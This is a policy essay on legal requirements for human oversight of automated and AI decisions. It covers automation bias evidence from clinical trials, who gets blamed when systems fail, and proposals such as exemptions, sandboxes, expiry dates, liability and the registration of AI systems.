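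Green also argues that these policies make flawed systems look safe. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed risk scores at sentencing because judges could disregard them, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that its errors matter if it does. Austria's employment service praised the precision of an algorithm that helps decide which jobseekers get support, but answered critics by calling it only a "second opinion".

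Green thinks an agency should improve its software or stop using it if the agency doesn't trust it without frequent human corrections. That seems right for a system as inaccurate as Michigan's fraud detector. It is less clear how much the oversight policies contributed to the adoption of these systems, since governments might have adopted them even without a reviewer to reassure the public.

### The MABA-MABA trap

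Crootof and colleagues call the reasoning behind many such policies the *MABA-MABA trap*. The name comes from lists engineers have made since 1951 of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Typically, machines are fast and consistent, while people are flexible and understand context. A legislator who puts a person in charge of a machine may expect to get both sets of advantages.

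But the strengths of a person and a machine do not simply add up, and the combination can end up with a person's slowness and a machine's rigidity. This is because the machine changes the person's job. Someone who used to decide cases now watches for occasional mistakes, which people find hard to do for long, and gradually loses practice at deciding.

Green adds a difficulty that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified in the 1980s. An agency usually buys software because it outperforms the staff in some respect, and then asks the same staff to judge its work. Green thinks that evaluating a prediction is harder than making one. This is plausible for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, but some work is easier to check than to do. A lawyer can confirm in a minute that a cited case exists, even if finding one would have taken much longer. Human review is more likely to work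 where the reviewer can quickly recognise a wrong answer.

### How a reviewer can add errors

Suppose a council's software refuses 10,000 applications for disabled parking permits, and an official reviews every refusal. The official reverses half of the wrong refusals but, misled by persuasive letters, also reverses one in fifty of the correct ones. The table shows the results for three versions of the software.

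| Wrong refusals by the software | Wrong refusals the official corrects | Right refusals the official reverses | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 180 | 680 |
| 400 | 200 | 192 | 392 |
| 100 | 50 | 198 | 248 |

Although the official is equally careful each time, review removes about a third of the errors with the worst software, makes almost no difference with the middle version, and more than doubles the errors with the best.

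In general, let *e* be the share of the software's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right outputs that the reviewer makes wrong. Review reduces errors only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*, which means that *e* must be greater than *f* / (*c* + *f*). For this official the threshold is 0.02 / 0.52, or about 3.8 per cent. The error rate of Michigan's fraud detector was far above any plausible threshold.

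Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, but some may be worse than others. With the best software, the official gives permits to 50 disabled drivers who were wrongly refused and to 198 people who do not qualify. This review is worthwhile if a wrong refusal is at least four times as harmful as a wrong permit. Laws that require a person to review only refusals, such as those on health insurance, make sense on this basis even where review increases total mistakes.

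Officials may also become worse at catching the software's mistakes as it improves, because the remaining mistakes are likely to be subtler and an official who has not seen one for weeks may stop looking. If the official stops overruling the software altogether, review no longer adds errors, but it doesn't correct any either, and the council is still paying for it.

### Experiments on people working with AI

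*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured how well people and AI did separately and together. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone, by 0.23. A difference of 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.5 medium.

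These results apply to different decisions. A state deciding whether doctors may use AI should compare doctors who have it with doctors who don't, and the first result is encouraging. A state deciding whether to stop requiring a doctor should compare the doctor and AI together with the AI alone. Where the AI was better than the person, the two together did worse than the AI alone by 0.54, and where the person was better, the two together did better than the person alone by 0.46.

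One team found both patterns when it gave people from the same pool the same kind of AI advice on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together only 69 per cent. In identifying birds from photographs, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent.

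Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the software. If so, better software makes human review less valuable, because there are fewer errors to catch and reviewers are worse at recognising them.

Combinations of people and AI fell short of the better performer when people chose among fixed options, as an official does when approving or refusing a claim. They did somewhat better at creating content, such as text or images, but that gain could be due to chance. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the experiments resemble the arrangement that many laws require. However, many participants were students or online workers rather than trained officials.

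The software in those experiments is now old. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because few researchers had tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the human authors checked just 30 papers at each stage, so some individual figures may be wrong. But the analysis reached much the same result as the earlier one from almost entirely different studies.

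It also found that combinations did better when people and AI handled separate parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it is plausible, because a person doing the part they are better at isn't second-guessing a machine that is usually right.

A reviewer can also fail by trusting good advice too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American physicians worked through difficult cases, half of them with access to a language model. Those with the model did not diagnose significantly better than those with conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who did not have it, although with so few participants the true gap could be anywhere from 2 to 30 points.

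### Automation bias in medicine

Most experiments on automation bias come from medicine, where researchers can compare a clinician's answer with a known diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes one in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions and made 12 of the last 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent correctly when it was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong.

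In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Wang and colleagues as evidence that the AI Act cannot make overseers resist automation bias. Forty clinicians from 20 Chinese hospitals each checked 200 knee scans for a torn ligament, once with AI and once without, two weeks apart. Bauer emphasises that 45.5 per cent of the mistakes they made with AI were due to automation bias, meaning that the clinician had been right without the AI but followed its wrong answer.

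There were 132 such errors in 8,000 readings, but the AI also led clinicians to correct 833 of their own mistakes. Their accuracy rose from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent. The AI alone was right on about 91 per cent of the scans, so the clinicians and the AI together did better than either alone.

The published figures from both experiments are detailed enough to calculate when review would reduce errors:

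| Reviewers | Wrong outputs they corrected | Right outputs they spoiled | Review helps if the software is wrong more than | Software's error rate in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced radiologists | 20% | 20% | 51% | 30% |
| Mammograms, very experienced radiologists | 46% | 18% | 28% | 30% |
| Knee scans, all clinicians | 67% | 0.7% | 1% | 9% |

Inexperienced radiologists would have made fewer mistakes by accepting every suggestion from the software, even though almost a third were wrong. Very experienced radiologists were barely more accurate than the software. The knee clinicians were much more accurate than the software, and would have remained more accurate until its error rate fell to about 1 per cent.

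Several features of the knee experiment probably helped. Whether a ligament is torn is a clearer question than how to rate something on a scale, where a near miss counts as an error. The clinicians also saw the patient's history as well as the scan, and the screen showed how confident the AI was. They were still poor judges of their own bias. All 20 whom the researchers interviewed denied that the AI had misled them. An overseer's assurance that they are alert to automation bias is therefore weak evidence that they are.

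Training does not solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. Each diagnosed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others.

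But they did not always follow the bad advice. Their first choice of diagnosis was right in 76 per cent of all cases, so they must have diagnosed at least about half of the sabotaged cases correctly, even if they got all the others right.

Another experiment used the newer model DeepSeek-R1 to help doctors classify deposits in the arteries of the neck. According to *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, junior doctors' most common error fell from 88 readings to 21. But in 33 of their 800 readings, they were right without the model and wrong with it.

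All of these researchers told people what the software recommended and measured how far they followed it. Real oversight could work better or worse than it did in these studies. Researchers plant errors often enough to study them, so a participant may grow suspicious sooner than an official whose software is wrong once a month. But an official can telephone the applicant, while a participant usually has only the case file. The best evidence for human review comes from studies of people who are good at the task themselves or who know something that the software does not.

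### Who gets the blame

The person who fails to catch an error may also take the blame for it. The researcher Madeleine Elish, whose work Khan summarises, calls this position a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the responsibility, which protects the system and its builders.

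Crootof and colleagues give two examples. After two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Boeing at first blamed the pilots. Investigators found that an automatic flight-control system had a design flaw and that Boeing had misled the regulator about the system, so pilots' training materials did not explain it properly.

In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another ship and ten sailors died. The McCain's new touchscreen controls had let the crew transfer the steering between stations without realising it, and the notice showing which station was in control was too small for the helmsmen to spot. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed almost half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on other destroyers.

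Something similar happened in Detroit after police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. Green reports that the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief told an interviewer that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", though he had previously admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the detective investigated badly, but the chief had chosen to give detectives such an unreliable tool.

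A law that makes a person responsible for a machine's output therefore puts that person at risk, and may reduce the pressure on those who could fix the machine. A California bill, AB 2575, would protect healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm. This protection is fair to a nurse who had no practical way to detect the fault. But unless the hospital or developer becomes liable instead, an injured patient cannot claim compensation from anyone, and nobody has a financial reason to prevent further injuries.

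### Making reviewers better

One reply is that this evidence shows what happens when agencies and companies prepare reviewers badly. Chiodo and colleagues cite Sterz and others, who argue that effective overseers need an adequate understanding of the system, enough self-control to act on their own judgement, the power to intervene, and intentions that match the purpose of the oversight. *Beyond Automation*, an article on medical responsibility, adds time and information to this list.

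In many notorious failures, the people responsible for oversight lacked at least one of these. The doctors who denied claims at Cigna had too little time, and the 737 Max pilots did not know enough about the system. These cases do not prove that well-prepared reviewers would fail. The Pakistani trial is more worrying because its physicians had training, freedom to ignore the AI and more than 12 minutes for each case.

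In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations again contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal showing how reliable its advice was in that case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9.

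The traffic light was based on ratings of the advice by three other AI models. The result is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep physicians in charge, but the models might have caught the errors without them. The trial didn't test this because it had no group in which software acted alone.

Other remedies change the order of work or what the reviewer sees. Green reports that people use an algorithm's advice better if they must record a preliminary decision first. Hiding unreliable outputs may also help. In a simulation, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* found that hiding such outputs improved results when the person was better than the AI, but worsened them when the AI was better.

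Explanations have a mixed record. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues associated them with larger gains over people working alone, but the 2024 one found no significant effect. Sarah Jabbour's team at the University of Michigan tested clinicians with deliberately biased AI. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, the AI lowered their accuracy by more than 11 percentage points without explanations and by about nine with them. The AI misled clinicians even though its explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density.

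### Checking samples

Another reply is to review fewer cases more thoroughly. If the council has 100 hours of an official's time for its 10,000 refusals, checking them all allows 36 seconds each. Checking 200 at random allows half an hour each. That is enough time for the official to decide each case from scratch without seeing the software's answer, which prevents automation bias. If 4 per cent of refusals are wrong, about eight of the 200 should be wrong. The council could look for what those eight have in common, correct the software and reopen similar cases.

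In the later stages of Utah's agreement with Doctronic, people review only a sample of cases. The experiments above had people review every case, so they do not show how well sampling works. Someone whose wrong refusal falls outside the sample gets no help unless the council finds the pattern or the applicant appeals. A sample of 200 also has about an 80% chance of missing a fault that affects one case in a thousand. Sampling therefore suits frequent decisions whose mistakes can be corrected, such as parking permits, better than rare ones that can do irreversible harm.

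### Reviewers who are not there to catch errors

Correcting errors is only one of the nine roles that Crootof and colleagues describe, and this evidence does not address some of the others. For example, a law might require a person in order to slow trading down or save a driver's job. Experiments can show how much accuracy is lost by requiring a person for these purposes, but not whether the purposes justify the loss.

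These experiments also show little about emergencies. An experiment in which half of the recommendations are wrong is a poor test of how a pilot will respond to a failure that happens once in a career. Chiodo and colleagues think even a person who can only stop a machine has a crucial safety role, and simulators are a better way to test how well people perform it.

Automation bias matters for a reviewer whose role is to explain a decision. A parole official who simply adopts a risk score has no reasons of their own to give, even if the score is right.

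## Proposals for revising the requirements

The outcome of the disputes over firemen and flight engineers depended largely on which side had to prove its case. Proposals for revising human requirements also differ on who should have the burden of proof. Some would make regulators prove that a task still needs a person, and others would make a company or agency prove that its software can do the task without one.

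### A right to automation

Legislators have proposed hundreds of measures to restrict AI but almost none to require it. Lobel (2024) argues in *Automation Rights* that this is a mistake, and that people should have a right to demand AI that outperforms humans, organisations should sometimes have a duty to use it, and the law should sometimes forbid a person to intervene. Lobel blames a double standard in which critics count the software's failures without comparing them with those of the people who do the job now, partly because people fear change and overrate their own performance.

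Lobel wants lawmakers to compare machines and people on six axes. Suppose a council is deciding whether software should process applications for disabled parking permits:

| Lobel's axis | What the council would compare |
|---|---|
| Performance | Wrong refusals, wrong permits, consistency and speed |
| Scale and access | How many applications each can handle, and at what hours |
| Opacity | Whether an applicant can learn the real reason for a refusal |
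| Detecting failures | How soon the council would notice a run of wrong decisions |
| Improvement | How much each is likely to learn from mistakes |
| Liability | Who compensates an applicant after a wrong refusal |

This is better than judging software on its own, and such a comparison makes Waymo's crash record persuasive. But Lobel does not explain how to weigh one axis against another. The council's software might wrongly refuse fewer people but give worse reasons for its refusals. The list also leaves out justifications that do not depend on outcomes. Someone who believes that only a fellow citizen should send him to prison would still believe it if the software scored well on all six axes. Lobel mentions experiments in which patients gave up better care to have a human decide, and calls this irrational. Some of those patients may have misjudged the software, but others may simply have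 wanted a human to make the decision.

Several of Lobel's examples show software helping people, which is weaker evidence than the claim needs. Airliners may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying. Lobel calls this a humans-out-of-the-loop rule, and it does show that a legal duty to automate has precedent. But the autopilot handles one function while two pilots stay on the flight deck to watch it, so the rule requires automation without allowing autonomous performance. The child welfare study that Lobel cites likewise tested tools that advise caseworkers. JPMorgan's program for reading loan agreements replaced a great deal of lawyers' time, but the bank adopted it without any legal duty.

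On road safety, Lobel cites a federal agency's figure that human error accounts for 94 per cent of serious crashes. The agency's statisticians had warned against treating the figure as a measure of cause. It also does not show how many crashes self-driving cars would have, and Waymo's record is far better evidence of that.

Lobel also claims that COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, reduces racial bias overall. That depends on the definition of bias. ProPublica reported in 2016 that among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk score. The developer replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. When the groups' reoffending rates differ, an imperfect score generally can't satisfy both standards. A duty to use whatever performs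 best would therefore leave a moral choice to whoever picks the measure. Lobel could answer that judges make the same choice without disclosing it, which is a good reason to measure judges' decisions too, but not to make judges follow a score.

Lobel's best example is clearing criminal records. In Michigan, when people had to apply, only about 6.5 per cent of those who qualified had their records cleared within five years. Lobel writes that no laws mandating automation exist, but Pennsylvania passed one in 2018 that has computers find and seal eligible records without an application. The case for requiring automation here is strong because legislators had already decided who qualifies, clearing a record helps the person concerned, and requiring a human to handle each case would leave most eligible records uncleared.

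A right to choose automation is easier to defend than a duty to use it. A patient who asks for software to read her scan takes the risk herself, whereas a duty overrides people's preferences. Overriding them is easiest to justify when they endanger others, as a preference for driving might. But a duty to use self-driving cars would still be premature, because the evidence on their safety comes mainly from taxis in a limited number of cities.

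### Keeping professionals in charge

Pasquale takes nearly the opposite view in *New Laws of Robotics* (2020), which proposes that AI should complement professionals, not replace them. Part of the argument is that professionals help decide what counts as doing the work well. A patient with advanced cancer may prefer fewer side effects to a few more months of life, and a good doctor works this out with her before recommending anything. Professionals also owe their clients duties that a software vendor does not. They can object when an employer adopts a bad tool to save money, though the doctors who signed Cigna's denials show that they don't always do so.

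The main difficulty with Pasquale's view is that many people cannot get a professional. Low-income Americans now get enough help with about 8 per cent of their substantial legal problems. His supporters can reply that AI will let each professional serve more people, but if it tripled the number of cases that legal aid lawyers could handle, low-income Americans would still lack enough help for about three-quarters of these problems. Public money could pay for more lawyers, but until it does, requiring a lawyer mostly protects people who already have one.

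Keeping a professional in charge can also lower quality, since people working with AI often do worse than AI alone. The best argument for still requiring one is that if doctors stopped reading scans, eventually nobody could tell whether a new version of the software was worse than the last. This is a serious worry, but a health service could address it by paying some doctors to keep reading scans without AI and comparing their results with the software's. That would take far fewer doctors than having a doctor read every scan.

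### Evidence before use

Because human oversight often fails, Green proposes that algorithms be scrutinized before government agencies adopt them. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the kind of decision involved, and produce evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. An agency could no longer answer doubts about its software by promising that an official will check it, unless it had tested whether officials catch the software's errors.

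Michigan could have avoided much of the harm from its fraud detector by investigating a sample of its accusations before the launch. Because 93 per cent of the unreviewed accusations were wrong, officials who investigated 20 could have expected to find about 19 mistakes.

Lobel's objection to double standards is a fair criticism of Green's procedure. A council would have to publish evidence and win approval to replace its officials with slightly better software, but could keep the officials without justifying anything. Delay also harms the people whom better software would have helped. Green's procedure could meet much of this objection if the agency also had to measure the existing process in its report. A council could also do a short review for parking permits and a long one for decisions to remove children from their parents.

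Crootof and colleagues propose that lawmakers specify the purpose of having a person involved, and then regulate the person and machine together as one system. American regulators take this approach to nuclear power. They examine the design of a plant's control room along with its operators' training and procedures, because an operator can't respond to an alarm that is hidden among a hundred others.

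A health insurance law along these lines might state that the clinician's job is to correct wrong denials. It could require the clinician to record a view before seeing the software's recommendation, limit how many cases a clinician reviews per hour, and make the insurer publish how often its clinicians overrule the software. If that rate fell almost to zero, an inspector could plant some wrong denials to find out whether the software had improved or the clinicians had stopped reading the cases.

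Rules this detailed go out of date, and legislators rarely know enough to write them. They can leave the details to a regulator, as Congress does with nuclear plants, but only they can choose the purpose. Some will prefer to keep it vague, because a bill presented as protecting both safety and jobs attracts more votes than one limited to a single purpose. Stating the purpose is also risky for the rule's supporters, since opponents can then show that the rule has failed to achieve it.

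### Whether to protect jobs by law

Labour advocates want more and stronger human requirements. Khan describes these requirements as a vital protection against job loss, but acknowledges there is still no clear evidence that AI is replacing jobs on a large scale. Workers can be harmed before that happens. Software that takes over a nurse's judgement may leave her with fewer skills, less authority and eventually lower pay. Khan expects detailed rules for each sector to provide the strongest protections, and recommends union contracts as templates because unions negotiate them to fit how a workplace actually operates.

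As the dispute over train crews showed, workers can also bargain away a guarantee in a contract but not one in a law. But only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union.

American courts disagree about whether protecting an industry from competition is by itself a legitimate purpose for a law. In 2004 the Tenth Circuit upheld an Oklahoma rule that only licensed funeral directors could sell caskets. In 2013 the Fifth Circuit struck down a similar rule in Louisiana. Neither case concerned workers whom machines might replace, and protecting wages is a more sympathetic aim than protecting funeral directors' prices.

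The moral case for protecting jobs is strong because the losses are large and fall on few people. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) followed long-serving employees in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs when their firms shrank. Years later they were still earning about 25 per cent less than they otherwise would have. Consumers who each save a few dollars on freight do not obviously have a better claim than a driver who loses a quarter of her income.

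Requiring humans to do a job is an expensive way to help workers whom software could replace. Suppose a law makes insurers keep 1,000 reviewers, at $60,000 a year each, whose work software could do equally well. This costs $60 million a year while the law lasts. Paying every reviewer two years' wages to leave would cost $120 million once, so after two years the requirement becomes the more expensive choice. After thirty years, most of the reviewers being paid would be people who took the job long after the software arrived. The requirement also doesn't help workers whose jobs no law mentions.

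Lobel wants retraining, education, taxation and social welfare to deal with job losses, but treats this as a separate question from whether the software is safe. Separating the questions makes the evidence clearer, but it also lets automation go ahead while workers wait for help that governments often fail to provide. For example, the federal programme for Americans who lost work to imports stopped taking new applicants in 2022, when Congress let it lapse.

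A legislature could allow a company to remove its human operators once it has paid for their retraining or retirement. Similarly, the arbitrators who let American railroads drop firemen in 1963 largely protected the long-serving firemen, who had built careers on the old rule, and let the jobs disappear as people left.

Protecting jobs is a legitimate reason to temporarily require that a human perform a task, if legislators openly state that purpose, but it is a poor reason when using a human makes the service more dangerous.

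### What the White House asked

In September 2025 the White House published the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which gave the public a month to name federal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI. The notice observed that most federal rules predate modern AI and often assume a human operator. It divided the obstacles into five categories, two of which cover most human requirements:

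- A *regulatory mismatch* is a rule that assumes a human but whose purpose an agency could still achieve by applying it flexibly, for example through a waiver or a pilot programme.
- A *structural incompatibility* is a rule that cannot accommodate AI because the law itself requires a human actor. Where the agency has no power to bend it, Congress may have to change the statute, or the agency may have to rewrite its regulations.

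The duty to set out warning triangles was a mismatch, while the federal law on who may dispense drugs is closer to an incompatibility, at least if "practitioner" means a person. These two categories mainly sort rules by who can change them, which depends largely on whether Congress or an agency wrote them. Whether a rule should be waived does not depend on how easily it can be waived. For example, the two-pilot rule for airlines is easier to change than the prescribing statute because it is an agency regulation, but removing a pilot could kill hundreds of people at once.

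EPIC, an American privacy group, asked the White House to withdraw the request, objecting that officials had asked which rules hinder AI but not which new ones the public needs. It argued that the public needs more protection where laws were written without AI in mind, and that removing those laws would reward companies that had ignored them over those that had spent money obeying them. The complaint about the one-sided question is fair. But EPIC's general defence of existing rules does not solve the problem of the warning triangles, which nobody in an empty cab can set out. A regulator can replace a rule like that and still protect motorists.

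A more detailed reply came from a think tank that applies economics to law and receives money from companies on various sides of these disputes. Fruits, Sperry and Stout (2025), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, point out that federal law defines an "airman" as an individual, and that pilots need a medical certificate, which makes no sense for software. They recommend auditing all such rules and amending federal law so that "driver" includes an automated driving system and "operator in command" includes an autonomous aircraft system. Regulators would set standards for what each system must be able to do. For instance, a car would have to stay in its lane and avoid obstacles, whether or not it had a steering wheel.

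Standards like these suit software better, but whoever writes them has to think of every ability that matters. The Waymo cars that entered a freeway closure could still have met a standard that covered lanes, obstacles and traffic lights. A rule requiring a competent human driver covers many such situations without naming them, because people use common sense.

In its *Response to OSTP's Request for Information on Regulatory Reform for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for wider use of waivers and for an end to the requirement that fully driverless vehicles have manual controls. It also wanted banks to be allowed to let AI decide whether to file suspicious activity reports, which tell the government about possible money laundering. The Chamber first stated that people must review and file these reports, then that no rule clearly permits or prohibits full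 automation. If the second statement is right, banks need guidance more than a waiver.

Human review of banks' reports of suspected crime has an unusual justification. A bank is not allowed to tell customers that it has reported them, so they cannot correct mistakes, and a bank that fears penalties for missing a crime has a reason to report too much. But software might find criminal networks that a clerk looking at one account would miss. A regulator could let software file reports in a limited trial and have investigators judge whether those reports are more or less useful than ones written by people.

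Both replies also asked Congress to override some state AI laws. Fruits and colleagues proposed overriding state rules on how companies design, train and test AI, but not general laws against fraud or discrimination. Their proposal might leave a ban on chatbot therapy in place, because such a ban is mainly about how people use AI. The Chamber's call for a single national standard could override more state laws.

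Federal agencies have since relaxed some rules that assume a human driver, for example by exempting Aurora's trucks and Zoox's robotaxi. It is unclear how much the request contributed to this, because Aurora had been seeking relief from the triangle rule since 2023.

### Who has to prove what

A government that wants to relax a human requirement has several legal tools, which put the burden of proof on different people.

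| Tool | Who must prove what |
|---|---|
| Exemption | The company must show that it meets the legal test, which for trucks means being at least as safe as under the rule |
| Time-limited pilot | The company must show that the risks are acceptable, then collect evidence for continuing |
| Amendment | Supporters must persuade a majority of legislators, who can set their own standard of proof |
| Expiry date | Those who want to keep the rule must make the case for it again |
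| Liability | An injured person must show that the system caused the harm and, under some rules, that someone was careless or the product defective |
| Compulsory insurance | The company must persuade an insurer to cover the risk |
| Registration | The owner must show who is responsible for the system, but not necessarily that it works well |

An exemption protects the public best if the agency has the staff to judge the evidence. An agency without that staff can defeat a good application through delay. General Motors asked in January 2018 for permission to build a car without manual controls. According to Fruits and colleagues, federal officials took 15 months just to invite public comments, and GM withdrew its application in 2020, still without a decision. The think tank's suggestion that agencies publish in advance what evidence they will accept would help both agencies and applicants.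 Waymo and Aurora might then have learned, before spending money on tests, that a dozen drivers per warning device was not enough.

Amending the law is a suitable way to change requirements that no agency can waive, but redefining a word can have unexpected effects. A driver has to stop after a crash and give a name and address, and can lose a licence or go to prison. If the law simply calls software the driver, somebody still has to perform these duties and face the penalties.

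### Waivers by default

Senator Ted Cruz proposed a much faster system in September 2025. His bill, reproduced in AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), would let a company request a two-year waiver of almost any federal regulation that affects its AI product. The responsible agency would have 90 days to answer, with one possible 30-day extension. If it refused, it would have to explain the risks, how likely they were, and why it could not approve part of the request. If it did not answer, the White House science office would presume the agency had no objection. That office could also overturn a refusal on appeal. Renewals could extend a waiver to ten years.

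Cruz's bill would change what a company has to prove as well as how quickly. The equivalence test requires that an exemption for a truck not make the road less safe, but under the bill the agency would ask whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The benefits include the company's own efficiency and any jobs the product creates, though the bill's list of risks omits jobs lost. An airline could argue that the money saved by flying with one pilot outweighs a small increase in danger.

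Kraus (2026) explains in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* that the White House could not use the programme to waive federal statutes or state laws, or to take away people's right to sue. It therefore could not authorise an AI to prescribe drugs. But the science office could propose waivers itself, and if an agency refused one, the office could appeal the refusal to itself. The programme would end after 12 years unless Congress renewed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules*.

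Congress had not enacted the bill by February 2026. In a report that September, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, attacked it as an unprecedented mechanism for broad deregulation. The bill's supporters are right that GM deserved an answer, but a deadline can force an agency to answer without treating silence as consent. An understaffed agency will miss deadlines most often when it has many applications, which is also when it is most likely to overlook a dangerous one.

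### Rules that expire

An expiry date would have suited Oregon's petrol law, which outlived much of the evidence for it. Fruits and colleagues recommend expiry dates or regular reviews for new regulations aimed at AI, but would deal with older human requirements through their audit instead. The argument for expiry dates applies equally to both, because either kind of rule may go out of date if legislators cannot foresee how AI will develop.

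Fruits and colleagues' favourite precedent is a 2004 law on private space travel. It let the Federal Aviation Administration license flights and protect people on the ground, but largely postponed rules on the safety of those aboard until companies had more experience. They credit the law with helping to create a successful industry. But Congress meant the pause to end in 2012 and has repeatedly extended it, most recently to 2028. An expiry date achieves little if legislators keep renewing the measure without examining the evidence.

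Space passengers also agree in writing to take the risk. Motorists who share the road with a driverless truck have not agreed to that risk, so the spaceflight precedent applies better to patients who choose an AI prescriber than to driverless trucks.

A sensible expiry clause would require an independent report a year before the expiry date to inform legislators' debate. It should also specify what happens if they do nothing. It would be reckless to let the requirement for human pilots lapse because Congress hadn't found time to vote, but the rule that only attendants may pump petrol could lapse with little harm.

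### Paying for harm

Liability lets a company act without permission and makes it pay if something goes wrong. The economist Steven Shavell explained in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that liability works best in place of a safety rule when the company understands the risk better than the regulator does, can afford to pay for the harm, and expects its victims to sue.

Driverless trucks meet these conditions fairly well, because their developers know the software and a crash is hard to hide. But federal law requires only $750,000 of insurance from most carriers of ordinary freight, a minimum set in the 1980s, and a fatal crash can cost many times that. Legislators would have to raise the minimum before insurance could serve much of the purpose of requiring a human driver.

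Britain has made claims easier to bring. Under its Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then claim against the manufacturer. The victim does not have to find a fault in the software. Insurers also have a reason to charge more for systems that crash more often, although they will struggle to set premiums for a new system with almost no record.

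Liability works badly for small wrongs that people rarely challenge. Suppose patients contest one wrong denial in 500, roughly the rate at which they appealed denials in the federal data for 2021. An insurer that wrongly refuses to pay a $350 bill would then lose about 70 cents on average. Damages would have to reach $175,000 before the refusal stopped being profitable. For such wrongs, a legislature needs inspections or penalties for the whole pattern of denials, because it cannot rely on individual patients to sue.

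### Registering AI systems

If software does work reserved for humans by itself, people need to know who is responsible for it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering AI systems as legal objects tied to one or more identified people or companies. Each system would also carry a machine-readable legal document that sets its limits. For example, if a company let its AI purchasing agent spend up to $10,000, a program would check each order against that limit before the agent could place it.

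A register linking AI agents to their owners would address a weakness in relying on liability, because a victim can't sue if nobody can identify the agent's owner. Blycha and colleagues add that making companies liable regardless of fault could discourage them from using AI agents at all, unless they had a practical way to manage and insure the risk. But a careless or dishonest owner may not register, so the scheme depends on others refusing to deal with unregistered agents.

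Registration would show that a particular company is responsible for a legal chatbot. Unlike a licence, it would not show that the chatbot gives good advice, and New York could still prohibit the chatbot from advising a tenant. The proposals to license clinical AI, by contrast, would also require a test of competence.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines a safety test with a rule about who is responsible. A company must satisfy the government that its vehicle can drive itself safely, under principles meant to achieve at least the safety of careful and competent human drivers. The government then authorises the vehicle and names a company, rather than the software, as responsible for how it drives. A person in the driving seat generally cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself.
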